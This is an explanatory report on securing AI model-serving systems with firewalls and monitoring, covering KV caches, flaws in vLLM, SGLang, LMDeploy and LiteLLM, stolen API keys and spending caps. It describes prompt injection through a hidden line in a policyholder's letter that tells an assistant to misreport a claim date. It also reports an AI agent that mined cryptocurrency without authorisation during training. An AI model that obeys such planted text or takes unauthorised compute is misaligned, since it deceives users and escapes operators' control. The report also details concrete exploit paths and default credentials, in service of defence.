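# Security Monitoring and Firewalls for AI Model-Serving Systems

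## How a model-serving system works and what it has to protect

A model-serving system is the hardware and software that receives a request, runs a trained AI model on it and sends back the answer. The models in this report are mostly large language models, which read and write text. Few organisations have the processors, data and engineers to run such models themselves, so most people use them through a cloud service.

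Operators protect these services with the same tools that protect a bank's website: firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, and monitoring, which records what the system does and looks for signs of attack. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of such services, describes three ways a language model is different. Instructions and data both reach it as ordinary language. Operators have to guard the model, but an attacker can also turn it against them. The same running engine also handles requests from many customers at once. Some attacks on a serving system are ones that web servers also face, and ordinary cloud security stops them. Others arrive as valid requests from valid accounts. Telling the two kinds apart requires some knowledge of how the system processes a request.

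### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance company rents access to a model from a provider. A claims handler opens a policyholder's letter and asks the company's assistant whether the claim arrived before the deadline. The question goes first to the insurer's own application, which is the client of the serving system. The application builds a prompt from standing instructions written by the insurer's developers (the system prompt), the handler's question, the text of the letter, and policy clauses that it has looked up in a document store (a step called retrieval).

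The application sends the prompt to the provider's gateway with an API key, a secret string that identifies the insurer's account. The gateway checks the key, checks that the account is within its limits, records usage for billing and picks a machine to process the prompt. Two prompts can differ in processing time by several orders of magnitude (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in Cloud*), so distributing requests evenly, as an ordinary web load balancer can, works badly. Gateways built for models therefore also consider prompt length and what each machine already holds in memory. Companies run gateways on their own side too. LiteLLM, the subject of *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026), commonly connects a company's applications to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

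The inference engine sits behind the gateway, where it loads the model and computes its answers. vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on a tool for emulating such engines, places the engine between the web interface and the low-level code for the graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how an engine handles a request. The engine splits the text into tokens (a token is often a word or part of one), replaces each with a number, gives the request an identifier and puts it in a queue. A scheduler then works in steps. At each step, it chooses which requests to advance, reserves memory for them, runs the model, adds the new tokens to each answer and checks whether any answer is complete.

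The model may output either an answer for the handler or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up the date of the accident in the claims database. The insurer's application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt through the gateway again, so one question can require several passes. The final answer usually returns piece by piece, and the programs along the way log the time, the account, the number of tokens and sometimes the text itself.

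### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference, the computing of an answer, has two stages. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on everything before it. The time to first token is therefore mostly spent on queueing and prefill.

For every token it processes, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. These never change once computed, so the engine keeps them. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the key-value cache, or KV cache, as this store of intermediate results, which saves the model from recomputing them over the entire text for each new token.

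The price is memory. The cache takes, per token,

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of the parallel units that do this work within a layer. Take a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Each token costs 327,680 bytes. If the insurer's prompt, with its letter and policy clauses, runs to 10,000 tokens, its cache fills about 3.3 gigabytes.

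Decode, by contrast, is limited by how fast the processors can read memory, because producing each token requires reading all the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes for this model. An answer of 300 tokens needs 299 decode steps after prefill, or roughly 42 terabytes of reading if the machine serves only that request. But requests can share each read, so a batch of 60 produces 60 tokens per pass over the weights instead of one. *GAUSS* (2026), which presents a simulator of model serving, describes the field's literature as largely a series of methods for keeping that batch full. The most important is continuous batching, which lets waiting requests replace finished ones after every token step, so that short answers do not leave idle slots while long ones finish. Memory capacity then limits the batch size, since 60 prompts like the insurer's would need about 197 gigabytes of cache,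 more than the weights themselves.

This is why many tenants share a machine. Processors reserved for a single customer would be badly underused unless that customer had enough traffic to fill a batch.

Requests can share cached computation as well as processors. If two prompts begin with the same text, the engine can compute the cache for that text once and use it for both. If 8,000 of the insurer's 10,000 tokens are instructions and policy text that open every prompt, only the other 2,000 need processing after the first request. According to *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing these caches, reuse can cut the cost per token by up to about 90 per cent. Gordic notes that vLLM has this feature on by default. Reuse also makes a matching prompt measurably faster to process, and Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) show in *CacheSolidarity* how one customer can use that timing difference to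 guess at another's text.

### The user's interface and the administrator's

The insurer's application only needs to send prompts to the engine and receive answers. The people who run the engine also use the network to load models, pause the service, cancel requests and change settings. A customer should never be able to reach these administrative functions.

According to vLLM's *Security* guide, the engine offers the functions for querying a model and those for controlling it from one web server, and its API key protects only addresses with certain prefixes, such as "/v1". The functions that pause generation, abort other people's requests or update the model's weights, where the engine offers them, lie outside that protection, so anyone who can connect to the server can call them without a key. The function that loads an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves,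 requires the same key as ordinary queries. If an operator has switched it on, any client with a key to query the model can also alter it.

vLLM recommends putting a reverse proxy in front, a server that forwards requests only to functions on an approved list. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* page gives the same advice for a second serving program, which has no access restrictions of its own on the interfaces that clients call. Engines of this kind depend on something else to stand between them and the public.

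### What there is to protect, and from whom

Five things in a serving system are worth an attacker's trouble.

- The weights, meaning the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the provider.
- Users' data: prompts, uploaded files, past conversations and answers. The insurer's system prompt belongs here, and so does the KV cache, since someone who can read the cache may be able to reconstruct the text behind it.
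- Keys and credentials, both the API keys of customers and the passwords with which the provider's machines reach one another.
- Computing time, which an attacker can use at someone else's expense or simply exhaust so that others get none.
- The correctness of answers. They should come from the model the customer is paying for, and nobody without the authority to do so should have steered them.

Correctness is the least obvious of these, and it can fail without a break-in. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of nine commercial providers serving Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints (network addresses at which a program accepts requests) gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Of the studies Zhou and colleagues collected, 44.2 per cent concern whether the model obeys its rules, and only 13.3 per cent concern whether customers get the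 service they pay for, whether it stays available and affordable, or whether anyone can trace its outputs.

An outside attacker has no account and can only target what the system exposes to the internet. An attacker who is a paying customer has a key and can send any prompt, including the thousands of well-formed questions needed to train a rival model on the answers. This kind of training is called distillation.

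Someone who writes a document the model reads may never connect to the system. For example, the policyholder who wrote to the insurer never connects to it, because the application submits the letter.

An intruder already on the server has got past the outer defences, perhaps through a flaw in the engine or a tampered software package. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes such an intrusion at the company, which sells access to models. Someone used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers and moved from there into other systems. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 software agents. On November 8 the intruder could also have watched live requests as the server processed them, including those in the service's confidential mode. Two customers' API keys were in logs. The flaw put three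 of the five assets at risk: users' data, credentials and, through the stolen keys, computing time.

The last kind of attacker is the insider, whose job gives them access. Noor and colleagues point out that an administrator with full privileges can inspect a machine's memory directly and take prompts or weights from it.

The serving system cannot undo harm done to the model before it is deployed. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, sorts attacks by the stage at which they enter and lists "none" under defences for poisoned training data, because the model's weights are fixed by the time it is serving customers.

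### Firewall, ingress and egress

*Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with different levels of security. The simplest kind, a packet filter, compares each packet's source, destination, protocol and port with a list of rules. A packet is a small unit of data sent over the network, and a port is a number that identifies one service on a machine. The filter does not examine the packet's contents.

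A firewall can filter both ingress, the traffic coming in, and egress, the traffic going out. For the provider in the example, an ingress rule might allow only the gateway to connect to the engine, and only on one port. An egress rule might block the engine from opening any connection to the internet, which would give an intruder on that machine no direct way to send the weights out. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend blocking all traffic in both directions unless a rule permits it. They also warn that attacks from one internal machine on another often don't pass through a firewall, so a firewall may not stop an intruder who is already inside.

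More advanced firewalls also read the contents of traffic, for example to reject an email attachment of a forbidden type or a username a thousand characters long. Products sold as AI firewalls read prompts or answers and try to detect attacks or leaks in the text. Unlike a packet filter, which applies an exact rule to an address, an AI firewall relies on a guess about what the text means.

### A test for conventional threats

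A threat is conventional if a rule about addresses, identities, permissions or software versions would stop it, and specific to model serving if the harmful traffic satisfies all such rules. The rules must still let honest customers use the service, so a ban on all requests does not count.

An unpatched server faces a conventional threat. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports a flaw in versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x that let an attacker without credentials exhaust the engine's memory and deny service to everyone else. Requiring every machine to run version 0.25.0 or later stops the attack, whoever sends it. Even before the update, allowing only the gateway to connect to the engine, and having the gateway require a valid key, would have kept out strangers, though not a malicious customer. The threat was conventional even before the fix existed, because the operator lacked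 a corrected version of the program, as with any faulty web server.

Now suppose the policyholder's letter contains a line in white type on a white background, telling any assistant that reads it to report that the claim arrived on time. The handler is honest, and the request comes from the insurer's usual address with the insurer's own key, goes to a function the insurer may use, and reaches fully updated software. Every rule is satisfied, but the answer may still be false. Zhou and colleagues explain that the developer's instructions, the user's question and the outside document should carry different levels of authority, but the model processes them all as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in current models enforces the difference. This attack is called prompt injection, and by the test it is specific to model serving.

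Permissions still affect how much damage the hidden line can do. If it told the assistant to email the policy file to a stranger, a rule denying the assistant outgoing email would prevent the theft, even if the model tried to send it. No such rule would prevent the false date, because that attack requires only permission to answer the handler's question.

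## Network firewalls and the flaws in serving software

When the insurer's application sends the claims handler's question to the provider, a firewall in front of the gateway can record the traffic's source, destination address and port, time and size in bytes. It usually can't read the prompt, because the application encrypts the connection and only the gateway can decrypt it. The record is therefore the same whether or not the policyholder's letter contains the hidden line. It lists the insurer's address, port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic), about 40 kilobytes in and about one kilobyte out.

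Addresses, ports and traffic volumes still reveal a good deal. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model fill 140 gigabytes, roughly a hundred million times the size of a short text answer, so a cap on outbound volume can hinder their theft without inspecting packet contents. If a serving engine that has never contacted the internet suddenly does so, the operator has reason to worry, whatever the traffic contains.

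### Rules along the request path

A default-deny firewall drops every connection that no rule permits. The provider needs to permit only three kinds of connection: from the internet to the gateway on port 443, from the gateway to the engine on one port, and from administrators on a separate management network to the engine's control functions. The firewall blocks everything else, including connections to services the provider has forgotten are running.

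Segmentation divides the network into zones with a firewall between them. The gateway might sit in one zone, the engines in another, and the account database and logs in a third, so that a break-in at one does not give access to the others. The intruder at NEAR AI started on one inference server, then reached a system behind a chat product that the company had already deprecated, and agents on an old deployment. An inference server has no obvious reason to connect to either. A firewall between zones might have confined the intruder to that server, although the company's report does not describe how the intruder reached the other systems.

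Network zones filter traffic by address, so an intruder on an approved machine can reach any service that machine is allowed to reach. Services should therefore also authenticate to one another with certificates or a shared secret, and refuse messages from any program that cannot prove it holds one. This matters between the gateway and the engine, and also among the engine's own programs, because a large model often runs as several programs on several machines.

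An egress allowlist names the outside destinations that a machine may contact. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), cloud-security vendor Sysdig's account of an attack on an inference engine, recommends that inference servers reach only the storage that holds model files and the services that collect logs. A gateway on the insurer's side needs a longer list because it contacts model providers. Microsoft (2026) advises gateway operators to allow only the providers they use and to block connections to bare IP addresses and unusual ports. An attacker can still send stolen data to an approved destination, for example if they have an account there.

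### Received bytes that run as code

Programs that work together on one model exchange objects such as requests and blocks of numbers. The sender converts each object into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes, a step called deserialization. Python's pickle format lets the bytes include instructions that the receiver carries out while rebuilding the object. This is convenient between trusted programs, but it also lets any stranger who can send the bytes run code on the receiver's machine.

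In *ShadowMQ*, Oligo Security researcher Lumelsky (2025) traced one such flaw through six projects. Lumelsky found it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, which accepted pickled messages over the network without checking who had sent them. Nearly identical code was in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve, because developers had copied it. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. A company that ran several engines so that they would not all fail together could have had the same flaw in each.

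To repair the flaw, Meta and Modular switched to data formats that do not carry instructions, while NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from a program holding a shared secret. vLLM made a newer version of its engine the default. The Hacker News points out that this left the flaw in the older version, so anyone who switched back was exposed again. In November 2025, Sarathi-Serve had no patch and SGLang had only incomplete ones.

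Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, also found thousands of the messaging library's sockets (open network connection points) on the public internet. Only some clearly belonged to inference servers. Those servers didn't need to accept such messages from outside, since the messages pass between an operator's own machines. A default-deny rule would have hidden all of the servers' sockets.

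SGLang still had flaws in its handling of pickle eight months later. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note on six vulnerabilities in the engine. One is in the function that loads an adapter. SGLang checked incoming pickled data against a list of forbidden contents, but the list was incomplete, so a caller with no credentials could get past it and run commands. Any list of forbidden items can have such gaps, which is why firewall guides recommend listing what is permitted instead. Another flaw allows code to run if the operator has switched on an optional component called the dumper. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with a safer format, but the setting that allows pickle between SGLang's own programs was still on by default.

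### Hostile model files

Most operators download the models they serve, often from Hugging Face, a public repository to which anyone can upload. A model file only needs to hold numbers, but some formats can also hold code. According to CERT/CC, SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can fall back on pickle, one such format, when it opens certain older files, so a hostile file can run code as soon as SGLang loads it.

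Model files that don't use pickle can still be dangerous. devtake's *A malicious GGUF file owns your SGLang server* describes a flaw in how SGLang handles GGUF, a file format associated with the llama.cpp engine. A GGUF file can include a text template that sets the layout of prompts, and SGLang processes it in a way that lets a malicious template run code on the server. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

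Ingress rules don't stop an attack like this, because the operator's own machine opens the connection and requests the file. Restricting engines to models from an internal store, where staff check files before adding them, reduces the risk. If a hostile file still gets through, an egress allowlist makes it harder for the file's code to send data to the attacker or download more tools, but the code may still run and could change the model's answers.

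### Making the server fetch internal addresses

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to request an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. This is easy to attempt against models that interpret images, because their interfaces often accept a web address in place of an image and the server fetches whatever is there. The address might belong to a database inside the provider's network or to the cloud's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs running on a rented machine.

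LMDeploy, an inference engine from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched any web address a user supplied. Sysdig ran a vulnerable version of it on a honeypot, a decoy server for recording attacks. The first attacker arrived at 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026 and made ten requests in eight minutes. The attacker first requested the metadata service's credentials, then tested whether databases were running on the machine and whether the server could reach an outside address. The attacker also listed the engine's other functions and tried one that breaks the link between the prefill and decode machines.

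The forged requests went to the same function that customers use to ask about pictures, and a customer with a valid key could have sent them. But the attack is conventional, and a rule that stops the engine from contacting internal addresses defeats it. The rule doesn't affect legitimate users, who don't need the model to fetch pictures from those addresses. Sysdig also recommends allowing only the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which requires a token that a simple fetch cannot obtain.

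The attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after an advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. LMDeploy's developers had published an advisory on the project's own page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig doesn't count from that earlier advisory because project pages are hard to search, although an attacker watching the project would have seen it. The gap may also have been shorter than Sysdig's figure, because a single honeypot records only the first attack on itself and other servers may have been attacked earlier. An operator who installs updates once a month would have been too late in either case, whereas an egress rule would have worked even before anyone discovered the flaw.

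Other serving software has the same problem. CERT/CC lists a request-forgery flaw in how SGLang handles image addresses, and the flaw also lets a caller read files on the server. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August 2026 that attackers were using a request-forgery flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing models, to steal credentials.

### Open administrative functions

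Attackers can exploit some of the worst flaws without specially crafted input, just by calling a function that answers anyone. SGLang has such a function, which returns information about the server. CERT/CC found that its reply included the server's API keys if the operator had set an administrator's key but no ordinary API key.

The flaw that exposes the weights appears when the operator has set no API keys. SGLang can broadcast a model's weights from one machine to others so that an operator can run several copies. Remote callers could use two of the functions that control this, one to prepare the broadcast and one to start the transfer, and receive the entire model. An operator can prevent the theft with any of three ordinary measures: an API key, an ingress rule that blocks the calls by admitting only the gateway, or an egress rule that blocks the transfer.

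CERT/CC had no patches to report on 30 July, and its attempts to coordinate with the project had failed. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), the official record of the weight-theft flaw, gives 0.5.15 as the last affected version. This does not establish that 0.5.16 fixed the flaw, because the record appeared on the same day as the CERT/CC note and 0.5.15 may have been the newest version at the time. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists a different flaw that lets remote attackers run code in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. NEAR AI says it deployed a fix on its servers for the flaw used against it in November and reported that flaw to the project, but it does not identify the flaw. Operators of SGLang should therefore not assume that a recent version is safe, and should follow CERT/CC's interim advice to keep the engine off untrusted networks, switch off pickle between its programs and disable unused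 functions.

LMDeploy shows the limits of patching one flaw at a time. Version 0.12.3 fixed the request forgery. In November, a second OffSeq notice (2026) described another flaw, present in every version from 0.9.0 to 0.18.0, that lets callers without credentials exhaust the server's memory. This flaw is in the same group of functions that the attacker on Sysdig's honeypot had explored in April, and operators who had installed the April fix were still vulnerable to it. A reverse proxy that forwarded only customers' queries would have blocked access to the whole group.

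### Gateways that hold many keys

A gateway may run on a cheap machine with no graphics processors, but attackers want the keys it holds. A company's LiteLLM gateway can hold the keys for every model provider the company pays, a master key that controls the gateway, the virtual keys it issues to staff and applications, and the password to its database. An intruder who gets these can run models at the company's expense or sell access to others.

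Microsoft described one such intrusion in August 2026. It assessed that the attacker had probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a function meant for testing connections to tools, and the other, in the web framework Starlette, could let a request past the login check. The attacker then searched the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, for words such as "token" and "password". The variables included the database password, which the attacker used to copy the tables of provider keys and virtual keys. The attacker also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed scheduled tasks belonging to rival miners, and added a login key to get back in later.

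The attacker's code tried three programs for sending out the stolen keys, in case any were missing or blocked. An allowlist of destinations would have blocked all three, because it filters by address regardless of which program makes the connection. Other traffic from the gateway carried signals hidden in DNS lookups. A firewall that checks only connections may let these through, so Microsoft advises operators to filter and log DNS lookups too.

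Microsoft found a more patient attacker in RAGFlow, a system that looks up documents for a model. The attacker changed the application to copy each provider key when someone entered it, and did not mine cryptocurrency. If an operator had replaced the stolen keys without finding the change, the attacker would have gotten the new keys too.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes how a leaked key led to a malicious release of LiteLLM. In May 2026, a configuration file containing a master key went into one of the company's public code repositories. Staff noticed, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter an experimental platform for software agents and found a token that gave full control of the company's code on GitHub. The attacker used that token to steal tokens from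 two engineers, then used those to publish the malicious version on 21 October. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier that week, so one stolen token could start the release and another could approve it.

The malicious version was available on the main Python package index for 1 hour and 43 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. In August, Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, had reported on other malicious LiteLLM releases that may have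 exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

Updating quickly and waiting to update both carry risks. A company that waits a day before installing any new version would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM release, but it would have installed the LMDeploy fix more than eleven hours after the attack on Sysdig's honeypot. Segmentation and egress allowlists help in both cases because they do not depend on knowing which version is bad. They help less on developers' laptops, which also install these packages and can usually connect to almost any server.

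### How many systems are exposed

Two counts from September 2026, both from companies that sell security protection, suggest that many operators lack even basic protection. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2 per cent of them, or about 735, had HTTP authentication, which requires credentials before the server answers.

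The other 98 per cent were not necessarily open to strangers. A server can answer a scanner's first request without a key and still require one for queries to the model, as vLLM does when an operator sets a key. A count of addresses also gives little information about what is running at them, which could be a hospital's assistant, a student's experiment or another researcher's honeypot.

Wiz tested whether LiteLLM gateways on the internet accepted "sk-1234", LiteLLM's example administrator key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 did, or 9.6 per cent. Anyone who had read the example could get into those gateways and obtain their provider keys, and in Wiz's tests the access sometimes extended to the owner's cloud account. The share among all LiteLLM gateways is probably lower, because Wiz tested only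 those reachable from the internet.

### What official guidance asks for

US government guidance recommends much the same measures. NIST's firewall guide sets out default-deny rules for networks of any kind. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the National Security Agency issued with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad, recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, configuring firewalls with allowlists and monitoring the network. It also recommends inspecting imported models in a separate, secure zone before deploying them.

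CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which helps operators decide what to patch first. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the September additions included flaws in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra, a workflow program that Microsoft had also found under attack. But the catalogue is a poor guide to which flaws can safely be left unpatched, since LMDeploy was not in it when Sysdig published its account of the attack.

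### Is AI security just ordinary security?

Cases like these support the popular argument that AI security is no different from ordinary security and needs only ordinary controls. According to this argument, most recorded attacks on AI systems exploit missing authentication, known flaws or stolen keys, and ordinary controls stop such attacks.

| Incident in 2026 | How the attacker got in | Relevant ordinary controls | Source |
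|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy honeypot | Published flaw | Egress rules, patching | Sysdig |
| LiteLLM gateway | Probably two published flaws | Keeping the gateway off the internet, patching | Microsoft |
| RAGFlow | Exposed application, exact flaw unknown | Keeping it off the internet, egress rules | Microsoft |
| Kestra | Probably a published flaw in the login check | Keeping it off the internet, patching | Microsoft |
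| MLflow | Request-forgery flaw | Egress rules, patching | Arghire |
| LiteLLM release | Exposed key that nobody revoked | Revoking keys, limiting what each can do | Wang |
| Inference provider | Unnamed flaw in SGLang | Segmentation, to limit the spread | NEAR AI |

The premise about recorded attacks looks broadly right, since most of the incidents in the table fit it, and RAGFlow and NEAR AI may too. But the seven published cases are neither a complete record nor a random sample.

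Ordinary controls stop these attacks only if people maintain them, and busy people can let them lapse. LiteLLM had a policy of revoking exposed keys but failed to carry it out, and it had temporarily relaxed its strong rule for approving releases. Wang adds that the attacker's stolen token had enough permissions to remove the approval rule even if it had been in force.

Some flaws are also unknown until somebody exploits them. NEAR AI ran its models under confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's memory from the machine's operator. This did not protect against a flaw in the program itself, because the intruder's code ran inside the shielded area. If the attack came from a valid account through the function that customers use, an ingress rule would not have stopped it either. Segmentation could still have limited where the intruder went next.

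The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were entirely true, because the record consists mostly of attacks that ordinary tools can detect. Microsoft's evidence is largely of programs starting, files changing and connections opening. A cryptocurrency miner produces plenty of these events, but a hidden line in a policyholder's letter produces none, only a wrong date in a reply that otherwise looks normal.

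Suppose, as a made-up example, that attackers carry out 100 conventional attacks and 100 that consist entirely of valid requests, and that monitoring catches 90 of the conventional attacks and 5 of the others. About 95 per cent of the 95 recorded attacks would then be conventional, although the true share is half. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we can't use the record to work out how common attacks made of valid requests are. Some evidence suggests that such attacks are found when someone looks for them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's honeypots recorded prompt injection alongside credential theft and cryptomining.

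So the argument is right that an insurer whose gateway accepts "sk-1234" should change the key before it buys software that reads prompts. But the insurer shouldn't stop there, because the hidden line in the letter will work just as well after the key is changed.

Alibaba has reported that firewall alerts led its researchers to discover an AI agent mining cryptocurrency without authorisation. This happened during training and involved no outsider, so it was not an attack on a serving system. Although the cause was specific to AI, an ordinary firewall detected the activity because mining normally requires a connection to other computers. The firewall would not have detected the agent misusing the processors for something that needed no outside connection.

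## Performance monitoring, stolen computing time and overload

Misuse that needs no outside connection still uses processor time, which operators already measure for performance monitoring. Performance monitoring tracks whether the service is available and fast enough, while security monitoring looks for signs of abuse. The two use many of the same measurements, but people respond to them differently. An engineer who sees requests piling up will usually add machines, and if a stolen key is causing the backlog, those machines will process the thief's requests.

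### Measurements that serve both purposes

| Measurement | An attack that would raise it | An innocent event that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in, per key | Someone else using the key | The insurer starts sending whole policies instead of single clauses |
| Tokens out, per key | Prompts written to produce very long answers, or mass copying of the model's answers | Developers switch on a longer form of reasoning |
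| Time to first token | A flood of long prompts | An edit to the first line of the system prompt |
| Queue length | Overload by expensive requests | A hailstorm that doubles the day's claims |
| Processor load | A cryptocurrency miner on the server | A busy hour with full batches |
| Cost per key | A thief using the most expensive model | A planned move to a newer model |
| Outbound volume | Theft of the weights | Engineers copying the model to another data centre |

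If a developer adds the current time at the top of the insurer's system prompt, the prompts no longer begin with the same text, so the engine can't reuse its cache and has to process all 10,000 tokens of each prompt instead of 2,000. Prefill takes roughly five times as long, and on a chart of response times this looks much like an attack.

Comparing several measurements helps distinguish a legitimate rise in demand from stolen use. After a hailstorm, the insurer's claims handlers send more questions, but they send them during office hours, from the usual addresses and to the usual model. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, lists unfamiliar regions, unusual models and activity outside business hours among the warning signs of a hijacked account.

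The provider and the customer each hold part of this information. The provider can see that the insurer's usage has tripled, but it doesn't know whether the insurer has just launched a new product. The insurer knows whether it has, but it may not check its usage until the bill comes.

### Stolen keys

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's paid access to language models, often with a stolen key. The thief can use the key from their own computer, so the victim may see nothing except higher usage. A cryptocurrency miner, by contrast, has to run on the victim's machine, where it may set off alarms.

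Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market that uses such keys. Sellers known as transfer stations, many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces, offer access to several providers' models at a fraction of the normal price. Their software forwards each buyer's prompt with a real customer's key and switches between keys. Many of the keys come from phishing, malicious software packages, or code repositories where someone left them by mistake. In some cases that Unit 42 handled, attackers connected an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone contained the theft. Victims had little chance of getting the money back.

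Many of the buyers are developers who just want cheap access. Their prompts are ordinary programming questions, so a filter that checks prompts for signs of attack would not flag them.

Shivam describes a theft of this kind from May 2026, which the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-term key to a company's cloud account and first checked the account's permissions. The cloud service refused access to the AI models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the access requirements in the administrative console. The account was then used to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, before the service's rate limits slowed them down. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, and CrowdStrike concluded that many came from the attacker's own customers. CrowdStrike did not give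 the final bill. It also reported attackers who use a hijacked account only to run up the victim's costs, which it calls cost harvesting.

Stolen computing time can be very costly for small companies. KPMG, the accounting firm, describes a three-person development team in Mexico whose Google Cloud bill was usually $180 a month. Someone stole the team's key and ran up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. That is about $1,700 an hour, compared with the team's usual 25 cents or so.

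None of these figures is a typical loss. Unit 42 and CrowdStrike sell protection against such attacks and see the cases serious enough for a victim to call for help, while a theft of $50 a month may never be noticed. Still, there seems to be a steady trade in stolen model access. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* covers an investigation by Pillar Security, which traced a commercial operation for stealing and reselling this access to one person using several aliases.

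### Baselines and spending caps

A baseline records how much a key normally uses, at what times and on which models. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 2,000 questions a day, each with a 10,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each question costs 3.45 cents, and a normal day costs $69. A thief who sent 200,000 requests of the same size would run up a bill of $6,900, equal to a hundred normal days' spending. At the speed CrowdStrike observed, this would take two minutes, so an email alert would arrive too late.

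A spending cap takes effect without human review. A cap of $207 a day, three times the normal amount, would let the thief make at most 6,000 requests, which would take under four seconds. If the Mexican team had set a cap at ten times its usual monthly bill, it would have cut off the key after about an hour at the thief's average rate. However, the gateway has to enforce the cap as requests arrive. Unit 42 notes that many providers set no limit by default and only add up usage for periodic billing.

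Alerts are still useful for smaller deviations, but they produce many false alarms. Suppose a gateway with 10,000 keys alerts staff whenever a key's usage exceeds three times its daily average. If 0.5 per cent of keys that have not been stolen do so on a given day, staff get 50 false alarms a day. If thieves steal one key a week, staff get 350 false alarms for every theft.

Caps can also cause outages. Once a thief has spent the insurer's $207, the gateway refuses the claims handlers' requests too. Giving each application its own key and cap limits the damage to one application. A cap also fails if the attacker can change it. Unit 42 found that attackers with a privileged developer account can remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts, so the right to change these settings should belong to a separate, better-protected account.

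A thief who uses little computing time is much harder to catch this way, because an extra 20 per cent a day looks like normal growth. In one case of unauthorised access at Anthropic, contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained an API key through a flaw in a data-collection platform, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the case came to light through an outside tip.

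The best protection against a stolen key may be for the provider to accept the insurer's key only from the insurer's own network addresses. A transfer station then cannot use the key, however normal its requests look. Unit 42 recommends such restrictions along with short-lived credentials, which expire before a thief can make much use of them. So LLMjacking is mostly a conventional threat, even though each request is well formed and carries a valid key. The address rule doesn't work for customers without fixed addresses, or against an intruder who sends requests from the customer's own gateway.

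### Short prompts with long answers

A customer can also overload a service with their own key. Web servers commonly limit how many requests each customer may send per minute or hour. This works when requests take about the same computing time, but a model can take minutes to answer a one-sentence request.

Suppose two customers each send 1,000 requests, spread evenly over an hour. One is the insurer, whose requests each have 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, as before. The other sends 50-token prompts that ask for very long lists and get 16,000-token answers. Prices are as above, and the engine produces 30 tokens per second for each answer.

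| | Insurer | Other customer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens in | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Tokens out | 300,000 | 16 million |
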